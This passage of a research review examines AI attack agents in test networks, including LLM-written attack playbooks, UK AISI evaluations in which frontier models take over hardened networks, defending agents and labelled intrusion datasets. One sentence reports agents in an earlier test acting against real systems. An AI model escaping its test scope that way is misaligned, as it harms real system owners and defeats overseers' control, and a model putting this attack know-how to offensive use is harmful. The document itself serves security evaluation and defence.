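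Steps that run may still not reproduce the attack in the report, so Choi and colleagues measured precision, the share of techniques in the playbook that also appear in the report, and recall, the share of techniques in the report that also appear in the playbook. Precision averaged 73.95 per cent and recall 52.48 per cent, so on average the playbooks left out nearly half of the reported techniques. In one example, 19 techniques appeared in both documents, two only in the playbook and 35 only in the report.

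Some of the techniques counted as missing were present in practice. The model tended to merge closely related actions, such as collecting files and compressing them, into one step with one label, which makes recall look worse than it is. But other techniques in the same example were absent, so a defender who used the playbook to check for alarms would learn nothing about them.

### Why a chain can fail when most of its steps work

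The 84 per cent success rate is for single steps, so an attack that chains several steps is less likely to succeed. If an attack needs *n* steps, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. The table shows *pⁿ* for the two rates that Choi and colleagues report and for two higher rates.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps needed | 10 steps needed | 27.3 steps needed |
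|---|---|---|---|
| 69.63% (before repairs) | 16% | 3% | 0.005% |
| 84.22% (after repairs) | 42% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 25% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 76% |

Choi and colleagues found that the playbooks for all eleven reports reached the attacker's final goal, usually to send stolen data out of the network. If all 27.3 steps were necessary and independent, fewer than one playbook in a hundred would run to the end.

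One reason is that an attack doesn't need every step in its playbook. Removing the login key at the end of the power-grid chain hides a trace, but no other step depends on it. Intruders also spend much of a real intrusion looking around, and much of what they look at turns out to be useless. A playbook that closely follows a threat report includes this activity because defenders want to know whether they would notice it.

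The steps aren't independent either. In one of the Korean reports, the attacker first gained control of a web server and sent later instructions through it. When the model got that first step wrong, all the steps that relied on it failed too. When failures cluster like this, more of the other chains stay intact than the formula predicts. Clustering also means that a single average can obscure the difference between runs that work almost throughout and runs that collapse near the beginning.

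The result for the eleven goals may also reflect how Choi and colleagues measured success. They counted a goal as reached if the playbook contained a step using the goal's technique and that step ran. In the office example, a step that sent a prepared file to an outside machine would count even if the attacker had never got into the payroll server. Their instructions also allow the model to write a placeholder when a real step is impossible. A placeholder that only prints a line of text would probably run without an error and count as a success. The researchers do not report how many placeholders the playbooks contained, so the result is weak evidence that the full attacks worked.

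Step success rate can also mislead because a model can raise it by leaving out whatever is difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 87.86 per cent, but its playbooks averaged only 13.3 steps and reproduced the reports least well. A short chain still has an advantage if every step must succeed. By the same formula, about 18 per cent of Gemini's playbooks would run to the end, twenty times the share for Claude's.

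### Comparing the two approaches

The published success rates are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Source | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The attack achieves its objective | 100% for lateral movement, 59.2% for impact |
| Choi and colleagues, by step | The step runs successfully | 84.22% after repairs |
| Choi and colleagues, by goal | A step using the goal's technique runs | All 11 reports |

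The figures of 84.22 and 59.2 per cent therefore don't show that language models write better attacks than Aurora's planner. Choi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running both systems' playbooks in Aurora's Windows environment and scoring them in the same way. They used ten threat reports that Wang and colleagues had also used, which were much shorter than the Korean ones and gave the model less detail to work from.

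| Measure | Aurora | Choi and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Steps that ran at the first attempt | 60.72% | 32.90% |
| Steps that ran after repairs | no repairs | 65.17% |
| Precision | 28.25% | 27.31% |
| Recall | 23.85% | 34.71% |

The final difference in success is small. The language model's playbooks did better on five of the reports, Aurora's did better on four, and they tied on one. Choi and colleagues appear to have used one playbook per report here, so another run might reverse the order. The difference is larger at the first attempt, when Aurora's steps ran almost twice as often. Aurora selects steps from a library of instructions that are known to work. The other system writes everything from scratch and needed several rounds of repair to make up for the lack of a library.

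Both systems also reproduced these reports rather poorly. Choi and colleagues' system recovered about a third of the techniques, compared with more than half for the Korean reports. The scoring method may partly explain the poor results, because it used only the technique labels printed in each report. One report had just five labels, and Aurora's playbook matched none of them.

Choi and colleagues write that Aurora continues to the next step after a failure, but Wang and colleagues, in the latest version of their paper, describe it as planning again. The test could not show which account is right because it used the attack chains that Aurora's developers had published, which are fixed playbooks with no planner. The 60.72 per cent result is therefore a fair measure of those chains, but it probably understates what the complete system can do.

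*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how much an attack's success depends on replanning. It tested a version of Aurora's approach that planned each attack once and then ran it as a fixed script. The opponent was a language model that read the target's logs and could block what it detected. Two security experts scored the attack chains 0.930 out of 1 for causal consistency, the highest of the four systems in the study, but they completed only 22 per cent of their scenarios, the lowest share.

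Against the weakest defender, which detected almost nothing, the fixed script succeeded in all 80 runs of four scenarios. In the fifth scenario, the researchers had blocked the main route in advance, and the script succeeded in only four of 20 runs. Its plan was logical but did not account for the blocked route. Zheng and Zhu had left out re-planning, so their result counts against fixed chains but not against planners in general.

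Several of Aurora's developers have since tried to keep the planner's logic without requiring a complete description of the target. In CheckMate, a system by Wang, Shi and colleagues, the planner still decides which steps are possible and which to take next. A language model carries out the step, reads the result and updates the planner's list of conditions. In the office example, the model could notice that the password it had found was out of date and leave "knows password" off the list. The researchers tested CheckMate on deliberately vulnerable systems and compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that had to plan for itself. Adding the planner raised the success rate by more than 20 per cent.

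## What attacking agents have done in test networks

In *APT-Agent* (2026), an attacking agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model succeeded in 59 of 70 attacks, or 84 per cent. The agent attacked seven services ten times each. Each attack targeted a single service with a known flaw, such as an outdated web server or database, so the success rate is weak evidence of whether the agent could cross an office network to reach a payroll system. Two other attacking systems running on GPT-4o succeeded in 49 and 19 per cent of the attacks, so the result depends on more than the model.

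A claim about what an attacking agent can do needs to specify at least seven things:

- the goal, since taking over one machine is usually much easier than taking over a network
- the network, including its size, its protections and whether its builders planted a way in
- the starting access, such as a password or a machine that is already compromised
- any human help, including hints in the instructions
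- whether anyone, or any software, responds to the attack
- the number of attempts and how many succeeded
- the cost in time and money

An agent's success can depend heavily on the information it starts with. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of publicly known flaws when given a description of each, but only 7 per cent without the descriptions.

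An agent's success also depends on the access it starts with. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a network, with and without a stolen employee credential. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took administrator control in every attempt when it had the credential, and was the only model that could break in and take over without one. The ranking also depended on the software around the models. Claude Sonnet 5 had come 15th, but pairing it with an inexpensive extra program changed the order.

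The number of attempts matters because an attacker may only need to succeed once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time therefore has an 83 per cent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't affect later ones. If a defender notices the first attempt and changes the passwords, the other four may be useless, so a success rate measured on an unwatched network can't be applied to a watched one.

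Studies also differ in how they decide whether an attack succeeded. Booz Allen based its scores on network traffic and machine logs rather than on the models' own reports. This is stricter than having another copy of the same model judge the attack, as Mamun and colleagues did.

Published studies often leave out some of these conditions or define them differently. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that their assessment methods often could not be compared. The review adds that an agent's final success does not show whether it stayed within its permitted scope or used a practical amount of time and money.

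### Single servers

One of the largest tests by number of targets appeared in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026), academic researchers ran 19 models against 300 purpose-built servers. Each server ran a vulnerable service alongside one secure service in the easier tier or three in the harder tier, so the agent had to work out which service to attack. The agents had general security tools but no information about their targets.

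The weakest model succeeded in 10.7 per cent of cases and the strongest in 69.3 per cent, or 32 and 208 servers if each model attacked each server once. The researchers ran the agents with a general-purpose framework, so the range is better evidence about the models than a comparison of agents with different software would be. Penetration ability rose with the models' general ability, which suggests that a new model could become a better attacker without special training in hacking.

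Every server in the study had a flaw to find, but a real server might have none that the agent could use, so the 69.3 per cent is not an estimate of how many real servers the agent could break into. The targets were also separate servers, so the study did not test whether an agent could move through a network or go unnoticed.

Models used to be particularly weak at multi-step attacks. Tech Times cites an earlier benchmark, CAIBench, in which models scored about 70 per cent on tests of security knowledge but only 20 to 40 per cent in multi-step attack and defence exercises.

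### A small network with nobody defending it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built The Last Ones, a test network that imitates a company's, to measure longer attacks. The institute divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control, and estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. On average, it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

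If all 32 steps were necessary and independent, an agent would need about a 96 per cent chance of success at each step, counting any retries, to finish three times in ten.

The average of 22 steps is harder to interpret because, according to TechInformed, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An agent that has completed two thirds of the steps may therefore have done much less than two thirds of the work.

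The institute's second test network, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure does not show whether it could attack industrial equipment. A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (results quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

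With only ten attempts, these rates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten attempts, and about 26 to 88 per cent for six. The improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be due to chance. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had completed that network before.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model, after Anthropic's, to complete one of the institute's attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Later tests on The Last Ones included Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 therefore performed at about the level Claude Opus 4.6 had reached in April.

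All these results come from a network that was easy to attack. Its builders had deliberately included a weak route, and the models already had access to the network when they started. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to a network, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

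### A hardened network

The institute's next major test, Zero Energy, removed some of these advantages. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose of Zero Energy is to test whether models can find and use a way through a network when nobody has planted one.

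AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with its twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

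Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time under the same conditions. Those conditions differ from the April test in several respects:

| Condition | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Full control of a company network, in 32 steps | Administrator control of the network's research section |
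| Planted way in | Yes | No |
| Starting access | Access to the network | Access to the network but no login credentials, plus extra access from a setup error |
| Human help during the attack | None | None |
| Defences | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated protection on the machines, but no security staff |
| Best result | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 attempts |
| Tokens | Limit of 100 million | Median of 73.1 million |

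The most important difference is that Zero Energy had no route left by its designers for a model to find, whereas the earlier network did. According to Zorz, the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier networks. A planner limited to its library, such as Bounty Hunter, could not have done it.

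The setup error makes the result weaker evidence that the models can break into a network, because it let them reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect started as an intruder who already had a foothold. They still had to get from there to administrator control, so the error doesn't account for the whole result. In the next version, the institute plans to test starting from the internet and starting from a foothold separately.

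Other conditions favoured the models too. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect credentials, because it didn't work well on the virtual machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released model.

The network's small size may have helped the models by giving them less to search, but the network also had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, any of which might have given them another way in. The models had no internet access, which the institute had begun to control more tightly after agents in an earlier test acted against real systems. More money, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

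Another set of tests suggests that the gap between the OpenAI models extends beyond this network. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed most of the challenges, so a perfect score on one hardened network does not mean that a model can break into every system.

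### Comparisons with human professionals

Some news coverage compared the five hours of the fastest Zero Energy run with the five months that people spent on the network, but Thesis9 points out that those months went into building the test. The institute has not reported how long human attackers would need to complete Zero Energy, and the 20 hours given for The Last Ones is an estimate.

An agent called ARTEMIS and ten human participants carried out penetration tests on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS did better than nine of the ten, according to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). The network was hundreds of times larger than that paper's own test networks, and it existed for ordinary use rather than as a target. This is good evidence that an agent can compete with people at penetration testing, although ten participants and one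 network are a small sample. A person or program that finds many flaws might still not get past staff trying to stop the attack.

In an older comparison, Hack The Box, a security training company, found that human red teams were still far better than agents at multi-step problems, according to BetaNews' *New AI cyber range launches to test autonomous AI agents*. The company was launching a product for testing agents at the time. The comparison also predates the models that completed The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so it is more useful for showing how quickly agents have improved than for judging what they can do now.

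### Networks with a defending agent

No human defender responded to the attacks in the institute's tests. Zero Energy's automated protection could block some actions, but no analyst read its alerts, disconnected a machine or changed a password. The results show that agents can complete long attacks without human help, but they don't establish that agents could avoid detection or keep their access once somebody started looking for them.

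To test part of this question, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent alone, then ran it again while a second agent defended the network by strengthening the machines' settings, watching for intrusions and responding to them. Both agents used language models. The researchers call a test network that changes in this way a *dynamic cyber range*.

Researchers tested three arrangements of defending agents on MHBench, an open-source platform for building test networks. The first put a single agent on a machine that the attacker was likely to pass through, the second put a separate agent on every machine, and the third gave one agent full control over all the machines. The attacker had an hour to collect flags, hidden pieces of data that prove it has reached a certain point.

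The researchers also used two larger, unpublished networks from a company that supplies exercises to governments and armed forces. One imitated a business and the other a military intelligence operation. On these networks, they counted the machines that the attacker fully controlled.

| Test network | Attacker alone | With a defending agent |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags, with the best defence |
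| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags, with the best defence |
| Military | 16 machines | No machines |
| Business | 11 machines | About 6 machines, at a third of the speed |

The researchers summarise this as a reduction in the attacker's success *to* between 0 and 55 per cent of its earlier level. The upper figure comes from the business network, where the attacker compromised 45 per cent fewer machines. A follow-up paper, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), describes the same result as a reduction *by* 0 to 55 per cent, which would make the defenders look much less effective, but the original figures support the first version.

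Balassone and colleagues report that, with no defender present, the attacking agent needed about 4 hours in total to take over the business network and about 48 for the military one, which spanned two organisations. Across eight MHBench networks, also undefended, it collected 67 of 164 flags (41 per cent), although it solved all the small and medium networks.

How much the defending agent helped depended on the model it used. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. On MHBench, the smaller model prevented as many flag captures as the larger one, although it had captured none there as an attacker. On the business network, it detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker still compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many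 as with no defender.

The favourable results warrant caution. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies alias2-mini, and others work for the company that provided the two larger networks. The military network was also well protected before the defending agent was added, and the researchers credit those protections with sustaining the smaller model's defence there.

In a follow-up, Balassone and colleagues ran 20 attacks on the same kinds of business and military network. In each one, the attacker imitated a named group. The defender started half an hour before the attacker, and each run lasted about six hours. They counted a network as compromised if the attacker gained control of its central accounts or spread to three or more machines. The attacker compromised the business network in all ten runs and the military network in none.

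This happened with both defending models, so the network seems to have mattered more than the defender. The length of the runs may also have mattered, because an attacker that needed about 48 hours to take over the military network unopposed would not normally finish in less than six. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of workable routes and were repeating the same scans. That is plausible for these attackers, but a stronger model might have kept finding new routes, as the models in Zero Energy did.

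The attacker in all 20 runs was Claude Opus 4.6, which had averaged only 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones. The defended networks have therefore faced a much weaker attacker than the one that solved Zero Energy. Holding against Opus 4.6 is little evidence that a network would hold against GPT-6.2 Astra.

A defending agent is also an uncertain substitute for a security team. It can read every alert, while human staff may get thousands a day and ignore the one that matters. But staff can phone a colleague to ask whether a strange login was theirs, and they are less likely to lock themselves out of their own network. An attacking agent's success against a defending agent could therefore overstate or understate how well it would do against people. Zero Energy had protection on each machine but no active monitoring or real-time response to incidents. In April, AISI planned future test networks with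 all three.

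## From an attack run to labelled test data

An attack on a test network produces recordings whether it succeeds or fails. Researchers can use them to test detectors only if they know the ground truth, meaning which recorded events the attacker caused. Making a labelled data set takes six stages: configure the network, generate benign activity, run the attack, record traffic and logs, establish the ground truth, and publish the result. Software attackers are especially useful for establishing the ground truth because a program can log every action as it takes it.

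### The network and its ordinary use

In *LMDG*, Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues (2025) simulated a small company with 25 virtual machines. They wanted to record lateral movement, so they gave each of the five departments a separate section of the network. The simulation ran for 25 days in October and November 2024, and the first attack came on day 14.

One program generated the artificial employees' daily schedules. It marked employees absent at random, more often at weekends. It then drew an arrival time from four ranges (abnormally early, on time, late and abnormally late), with on time the most likely, and added a finishing time, breaks and sometimes lunch. A second program logged in as the employee at those times and carried out actions selected from a script for the department, such as browsing the web or using an internal server. The researchers had created 22 user accounts but used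 only 11 of them for this, so half the accounts had no ordinary activity for a detector to learn from.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tried two other sources of benign activity. Volunteers edited documents, installed updates, watched videos and played games on the test machines. A language model that can operate a computer also did routine browsing and office work, which is cheaper than recruiting people and easier to repeat. The AI agent played only the harmless user, and the attacks followed a fixed sequence.

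Ordinary users make the recordings more realistic but make it harder to tell which events belong to the attack. *CAM-LDS* (Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out, except for a few actions that an attack needed, such as a victim opening a file. Even so, the idle machines kept writing log entries as they ran scheduled jobs and set their clocks. The researchers recorded the ten minutes before each attack and then deleted every later entry that matched one from this period, ignoring differences in timestamps, counters and random values. This may also have deleted some traces of the attacks, so they published the logs both with and without the filtering.

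The network must also start each run in a known state, or traces of one attack will appear in the recording of the next. Landauer and colleagues rebuilt the network from scratch for every run and waited 15 minutes for the machines to settle.

### The attack and its traces

Landauer and colleagues chose the attacks in *CAM-LDS* from the 216 techniques then in ATT&CK. They kept those that should leave traces in logs, that worked on Linux and that a program could carry out without human help. This left 122 techniques, of which 81 ended up in seven attack scenarios. Some scenarios had alternative routes, so there were 34 runs, with 243 distinct steps across them. AttackMate, the playbook tool from the same institute, carried out the attacks.

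The researchers collected 18 kinds of records, including system logs, logins, web requests, measurements of each machine's workload, and alerts from two detectors. A single scan for weaknesses produced more than 40,000 entries in one type of log, while 45 of the 243 steps (18.5 per cent) left no log entries after filtering. A detector that reads only these logs cannot catch those 45 steps. The share might be higher for a random selection of ATT&CK techniques, because the researchers had excluded techniques that were unlikely to leave traces.

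The same action can also leave different records. In three scenarios the attacker read the same file of stored passwords. One run left the full instruction in the logs, another left only the file's name, and in the third the instruction appeared in a different log. Labelling the data by searching for one specific entry would have missed some of these reads.

Mabrouk and colleagues recorded both traffic and logs. The traffic took up 901 of the data set's 944 gigabytes, but the logs contain most of the information about which program did what. The 35 attacks were versions and repetitions of seven scenarios, each with several stages and up to seven moves between machines, accounts or parts of the network. Only three scenarios succeeded, but the researchers kept the other four because real attackers fail too. They marked each step as successful or unsuccessful, so users of the data can check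 whether a detector notices failed attempts or only completed intrusions.

### Why the attacker's log is not enough

When people carry out the attack, someone has to work out afterwards what they did. Landauer and colleagues cite CasinoLimit, a data set for which 114 penetration testers attacked an imitation casino's network and researchers then labelled the recordings by hand. Another project replaced student attackers with scripts for its second data set, and its developers reported fewer timestamp and labelling errors. An attacking program can record the time, target and purpose of each action, so nobody has to remember them.

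The program's log lists actions, while a detector reads events, and one action can cause thousands of events on several machines. Some events arrive late because a machine stores log entries for a while before writing them. Unrelated events also occur during the attack. The researcher therefore needs a rule that connects each action to its events.

The three common labelling rules use time, machine or process ancestry. Suppose an attacker controls the receptionist's computer, and the attacker's log shows that the attack ran from 10:00 to 10:03. A time rule labels everything in those three minutes as an attack. A machine rule labels everything the receptionist's computer does. An ancestry rule labels everything done by the attacker's program, the programs it started, the programs those started, and so on. The table applies the rules to six events, with mistakes in bold.

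| Time | Event | Correct label | Time rule | Machine rule | Ancestry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:58 | The receptionist opens a letter | benign | benign | **attack** | benign |
| 10:00 | The attacker's program starts a search for passwords | attack | attack | attack | attack |
| 10:01 | The receptionist's mail program collects new mail | benign | **attack** | **attack** | benign |
| 10:01 | The accountant opens the payroll at another desk | benign | **attack** | benign | benign |
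| 10:02 | The payroll server's file service sends the payroll to the attacker | attack | attack | **benign** | **benign** |
| 10:04 | The password search writes its last results | attack | **benign** | attack | attack |

The time rule makes three mistakes because it cannot tell the attacker from people working at the same moment and it misses the late event. It works much better on an idle network, so Landauer and colleagues used it on one. They also had AttackMate pause for at least 15 seconds between steps to make late entries less likely to run into the next step, but they still expect some wrong labels.

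The machine rule also makes three mistakes here. It would be a good choice if the attacker had a computer that nobody else used, but it works badly for lateral movement because people are still using the computers and accounts that the attacker takes over.

The ancestry rule mislabels one event. The file service acted on the attacker's request, but it was already running before the attack, so it does not descend from the attacker's program. The rule labels the late event correctly only if the researcher allows some extra time after the logged end of the attack.

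*LMDG* uses a version of the ancestry rule, which Mabrouk and colleagues call process tree labelling. It works as follows:

1. For each attack step, the researchers list the process number of Caldera's program on the compromised machine and the step's start and end times.
2. The labelling software searches the machine's log for every process that this program started during the step, then for the processes that those started, until it has a complete tree.
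3. It labels all log entries from processes in the tree during that time with the scenario, the step, the ATT&CK technique and whether the step succeeded.
4. Windows can log which process opened each network connection, so the software labels the connections in the same way. Researchers can then find the matching traffic in the recordings.

An earlier system, LADEMU, also built process trees from Caldera attacks. According to Mabrouk and colleagues, it labelled harmless processes as malicious if they interacted with the attacker's, and it stopped labelling at the finish time Caldera recorded. Their version labels only the processes in the tree and continues for a while after the finish time. This avoids labelling everything a harmless program did in that period as malicious, but it would miss cases like the file service. Mabrouk and colleagues consider their method the most accurate automatic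 one. Their reasons are sensible, but they have not measured how many labels are wrong.

The ancestry rule also needs a program on the target machine to serve as the root of the tree. Caldera installs one, but a detector trained on data that includes its messages to the central server could learn to recognise Caldera instead of attacks, so Mabrouk and colleagues filtered those messages out. AttackMate works from a separate machine and installs no such program. This is closer to how an outside attacker operates, but it leaves no obvious root, so the researchers have to rely on time, which can make the labels less precise.

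Cai and colleagues based their labels on the attack plan. They used two attack chains published with Aurora and marked as malicious every process, file, setting and connection directly involved in the planned actions. This method is simple and gives each label a clear reason. But planned steps can fail. When Choi and colleagues ran ten of Aurora's published chains, only about 61 per cent of the steps worked. A label based on a failed step might refer to a file that never existed. Checking the plan against the attacker's log and the machine's log would catch many such errors.

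### Publishing the recordings

Landauer and colleagues released the raw logs, the playbooks and the code that builds their network, so other researchers can repeat the attacks. They did not have to remove private information, because there were no real users. They also included the machines' settings, which can help an investigator work out whether an attack was possible.

Size is a practical obstacle. The *LMDG* recordings take up 527 gigabytes compressed, or 253 without the traffic recorded at the routers. Someone whose detector reads only machine logs has no use for much of this data.

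### How autonomous were the attackers?

These attackers made few decisions during the attack. AttackMate followed playbooks. Cai and colleagues ran each chain once, as a fixed sequence that a planner had assembled earlier. Landauer and colleagues classify the Caldera attacks in *LMDG* as scripted.

This is typical. Landauer and colleagues list 24 data sets, including their own, and 22 of them contain attacks. Scripts carried out the attacks in 14 of these and people in the other eight. The list has no category for software that chooses its own attack steps.

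*Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (Sommestad, 2026) describes recordings of Lore, the tool that Holm and Helgeson had compared with Caldera, attacking a test network. Lore selected its actions from a pool during the attack. The network hosted ADS-24, an invented system for tracking maintenance, buying spare parts and storing salaries, which had 37 machines in four sections. The Swedish Defence Research Agency runs the test network, called Crate.

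Lore had two configurations. In the guided one, it ignored machines that were not on the fastest route to its target. In the exploratory one, it could also attack machines that did not bring it closer to the target, which made it more flexible and less predictable. It always started on the same machine, which the defenders could not monitor or shut down, so they could slow Lore down but never remove it completely.

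The recordings date from April and May 2026. Each lasted two hours and contained one attack, and the test network returned to the same saved state before the next. Four kinds of defender took turns:

- one that did nothing
- one that followed a simple rule, defending any machine on which it saw signs of an attack
- one that had learned its behaviour in a simulator
- one that had learned in a simulator with some false and missing alarms

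A defender could switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The researchers also varied the attacker's configuration and whether artificial users and up to three machines were present.

If a defender switches off the machine that a playbook needs next, the remaining steps will probably fail and the rest of the recording will contain little of interest. Lore is autonomous and could choose another action, so recordings of its attacks can show how an attack changes in response to a defence, which neither *LMDG* nor *CAM-LDS* was designed to do.

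When an attacker makes its own choices, nobody knows the sequence of steps beforehand, so its log is more important. The defenders could not access Lore's log. It is in a separate file from the alerts, so anyone labelling individual events has to match the two, with the same difficulties as in the office example.

The release also lists known faults. In some recordings, the artificial users switched machines back on after a defender had turned them off. In others, blocking a machine's traffic also stopped its alerts from reaching the defender. The summary file marks the affected recordings so researchers can exclude them. One of the scores for the defenders counts false alarms as real ones, and Sommestad warns it is unreliable.

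| Data set | What chose the attack steps | Benign activity | Basis of the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LMDG* | The researchers, using Caldera | Scripted employees | Process ancestry and time |
| *CAM-LDS* | The researchers, using AttackMate | Almost none | Time |
| Cai and colleagues' data | Aurora's planner, before the attack | Volunteers and a language model | The attack plan |
| ADS-24/Crate | Lore, during the attack | Scripted users in some recordings | Lore's action log |

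### Scoring detectors

The simplest use of labelled data is to run a detector on it and count the mistakes. Landauer and colleagues did this with two widely used free detectors on their standard rules: Wazuh, which reads machine logs, and Suricata, which reads network traffic. Of the 198 attack steps that left log entries, only 43 set off an alert of at least low severity. Another 20 produced just an informational message from Wazuh.

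The rules missed 155 of the 198 steps, but many of these were things that administrators do every day, which the rules are designed not to flag so as to avoid false alarms. A defender also doesn't need to notice every step, because one early alert can be enough if somebody acts on it. The network had almost no ordinary users, so the test could not measure how many false alarms the same rules would cause in a working office.

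Counting events can also be misleading. A detector that flagged only the scan, with its 40,000 log entries, would have a high detection rate by event even though it detected just one of the attacker's actions. Cai and colleagues suggest scoring each ATT&CK technique separately and reporting the share of techniques on which the detector is good enough.

They also propose giving more weight to early detection. Their time-weighted detection rate is

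*R_w* = (total weight of the attack events detected) ÷ (total weight of all attack events)

where the weight of an event falls as the attack proceeds. Suppose an attack on the office has four events, evenly spaced in time: a break-in, a password search, a login to the payroll server and the theft of the payroll. If the weight falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the events have weights of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A detector that notices only the first two scores 83 per cent, and one that notices only the last two scores 17 per cent. Both have an ordinary detection rate of 50 per cent, but the second raises the alarm when it is almost too late. These scores need labels with a time and a technique, which an attacking program's log can supply. Cai and colleagues have not yet calculated either score for their own data.

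#### Aurora's 250 attacks

Wang and colleagues used Aurora to test three graph-based detectors, NoDoze, ProvDetector and FLASH, on a much wider range of attacks, 250 in total. ProvDetector's true positive rate was 48.16 per cent, with an interval from 29.61 to 60.14 per cent.

That interval is wide for so many attacks. If each attack had counted as either caught or missed, chance alone would give a margin of only about six percentage points either way. ProvDetector therefore probably did much better on some attacks than on others, so its average doesn't reliably predict how it would handle any particular one.

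The detectors did worse than in earlier studies. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harder attacks, which is plausible because Aurora's attacks are newer and more varied than those in the old data sets. Another possible cause is that the detectors had only five hours of benign activity to learn from. In a real office, five hours might not include a nightly backup, a software update or the monthly payroll run, and a detector that had never seen these could mistake them for attacks.

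Too little training data would mainly cause false alarms, but it can also cause missed attacks. A detector typically scores each event or sequence of events by how unusual it is and raises an alarm above some threshold. If it was trained on too little ordinary activity, it will give many harmless events high scores. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms will also make it miss more attacks.

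Researchers could separate the two explanations by running older attacks, which these detectors used to catch, on Aurora's test network after the same five hours of training. If the detectors missed those too, the difficulty of the new attacks would not be the main reason for the low detection rate. Researchers could also train the detectors for several weeks and repeat the 250 attacks. If the detection rate stayed low, the attacks' difficulty would be the better explanation.

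#### Eight detectors and two attacks

Cai and colleagues, some of whom helped develop Aurora, later tested eight detectors on two of Aurora's attack chains. They scored each detector on the individual items it flagged, such as processes and files. One attack had 20 malicious items and the other had 44.

| Detector | Attack A: malicious items found (of 20) | Attack A: false alarms | Attack B: malicious items found (of 44) | Attack B: false alarms |
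|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 20 | 88,235 | 44 | 13,202 |
| MAGIC | 20 | 24,843 | 42 | 2,074 |
| FLASH | 11 | 55,080 | 15 | 5,632 |
| NodLink | 1 | 9,219 | 13 | 1,306 |
| Orthrus | 0 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Kairos, R-CAID and Velox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

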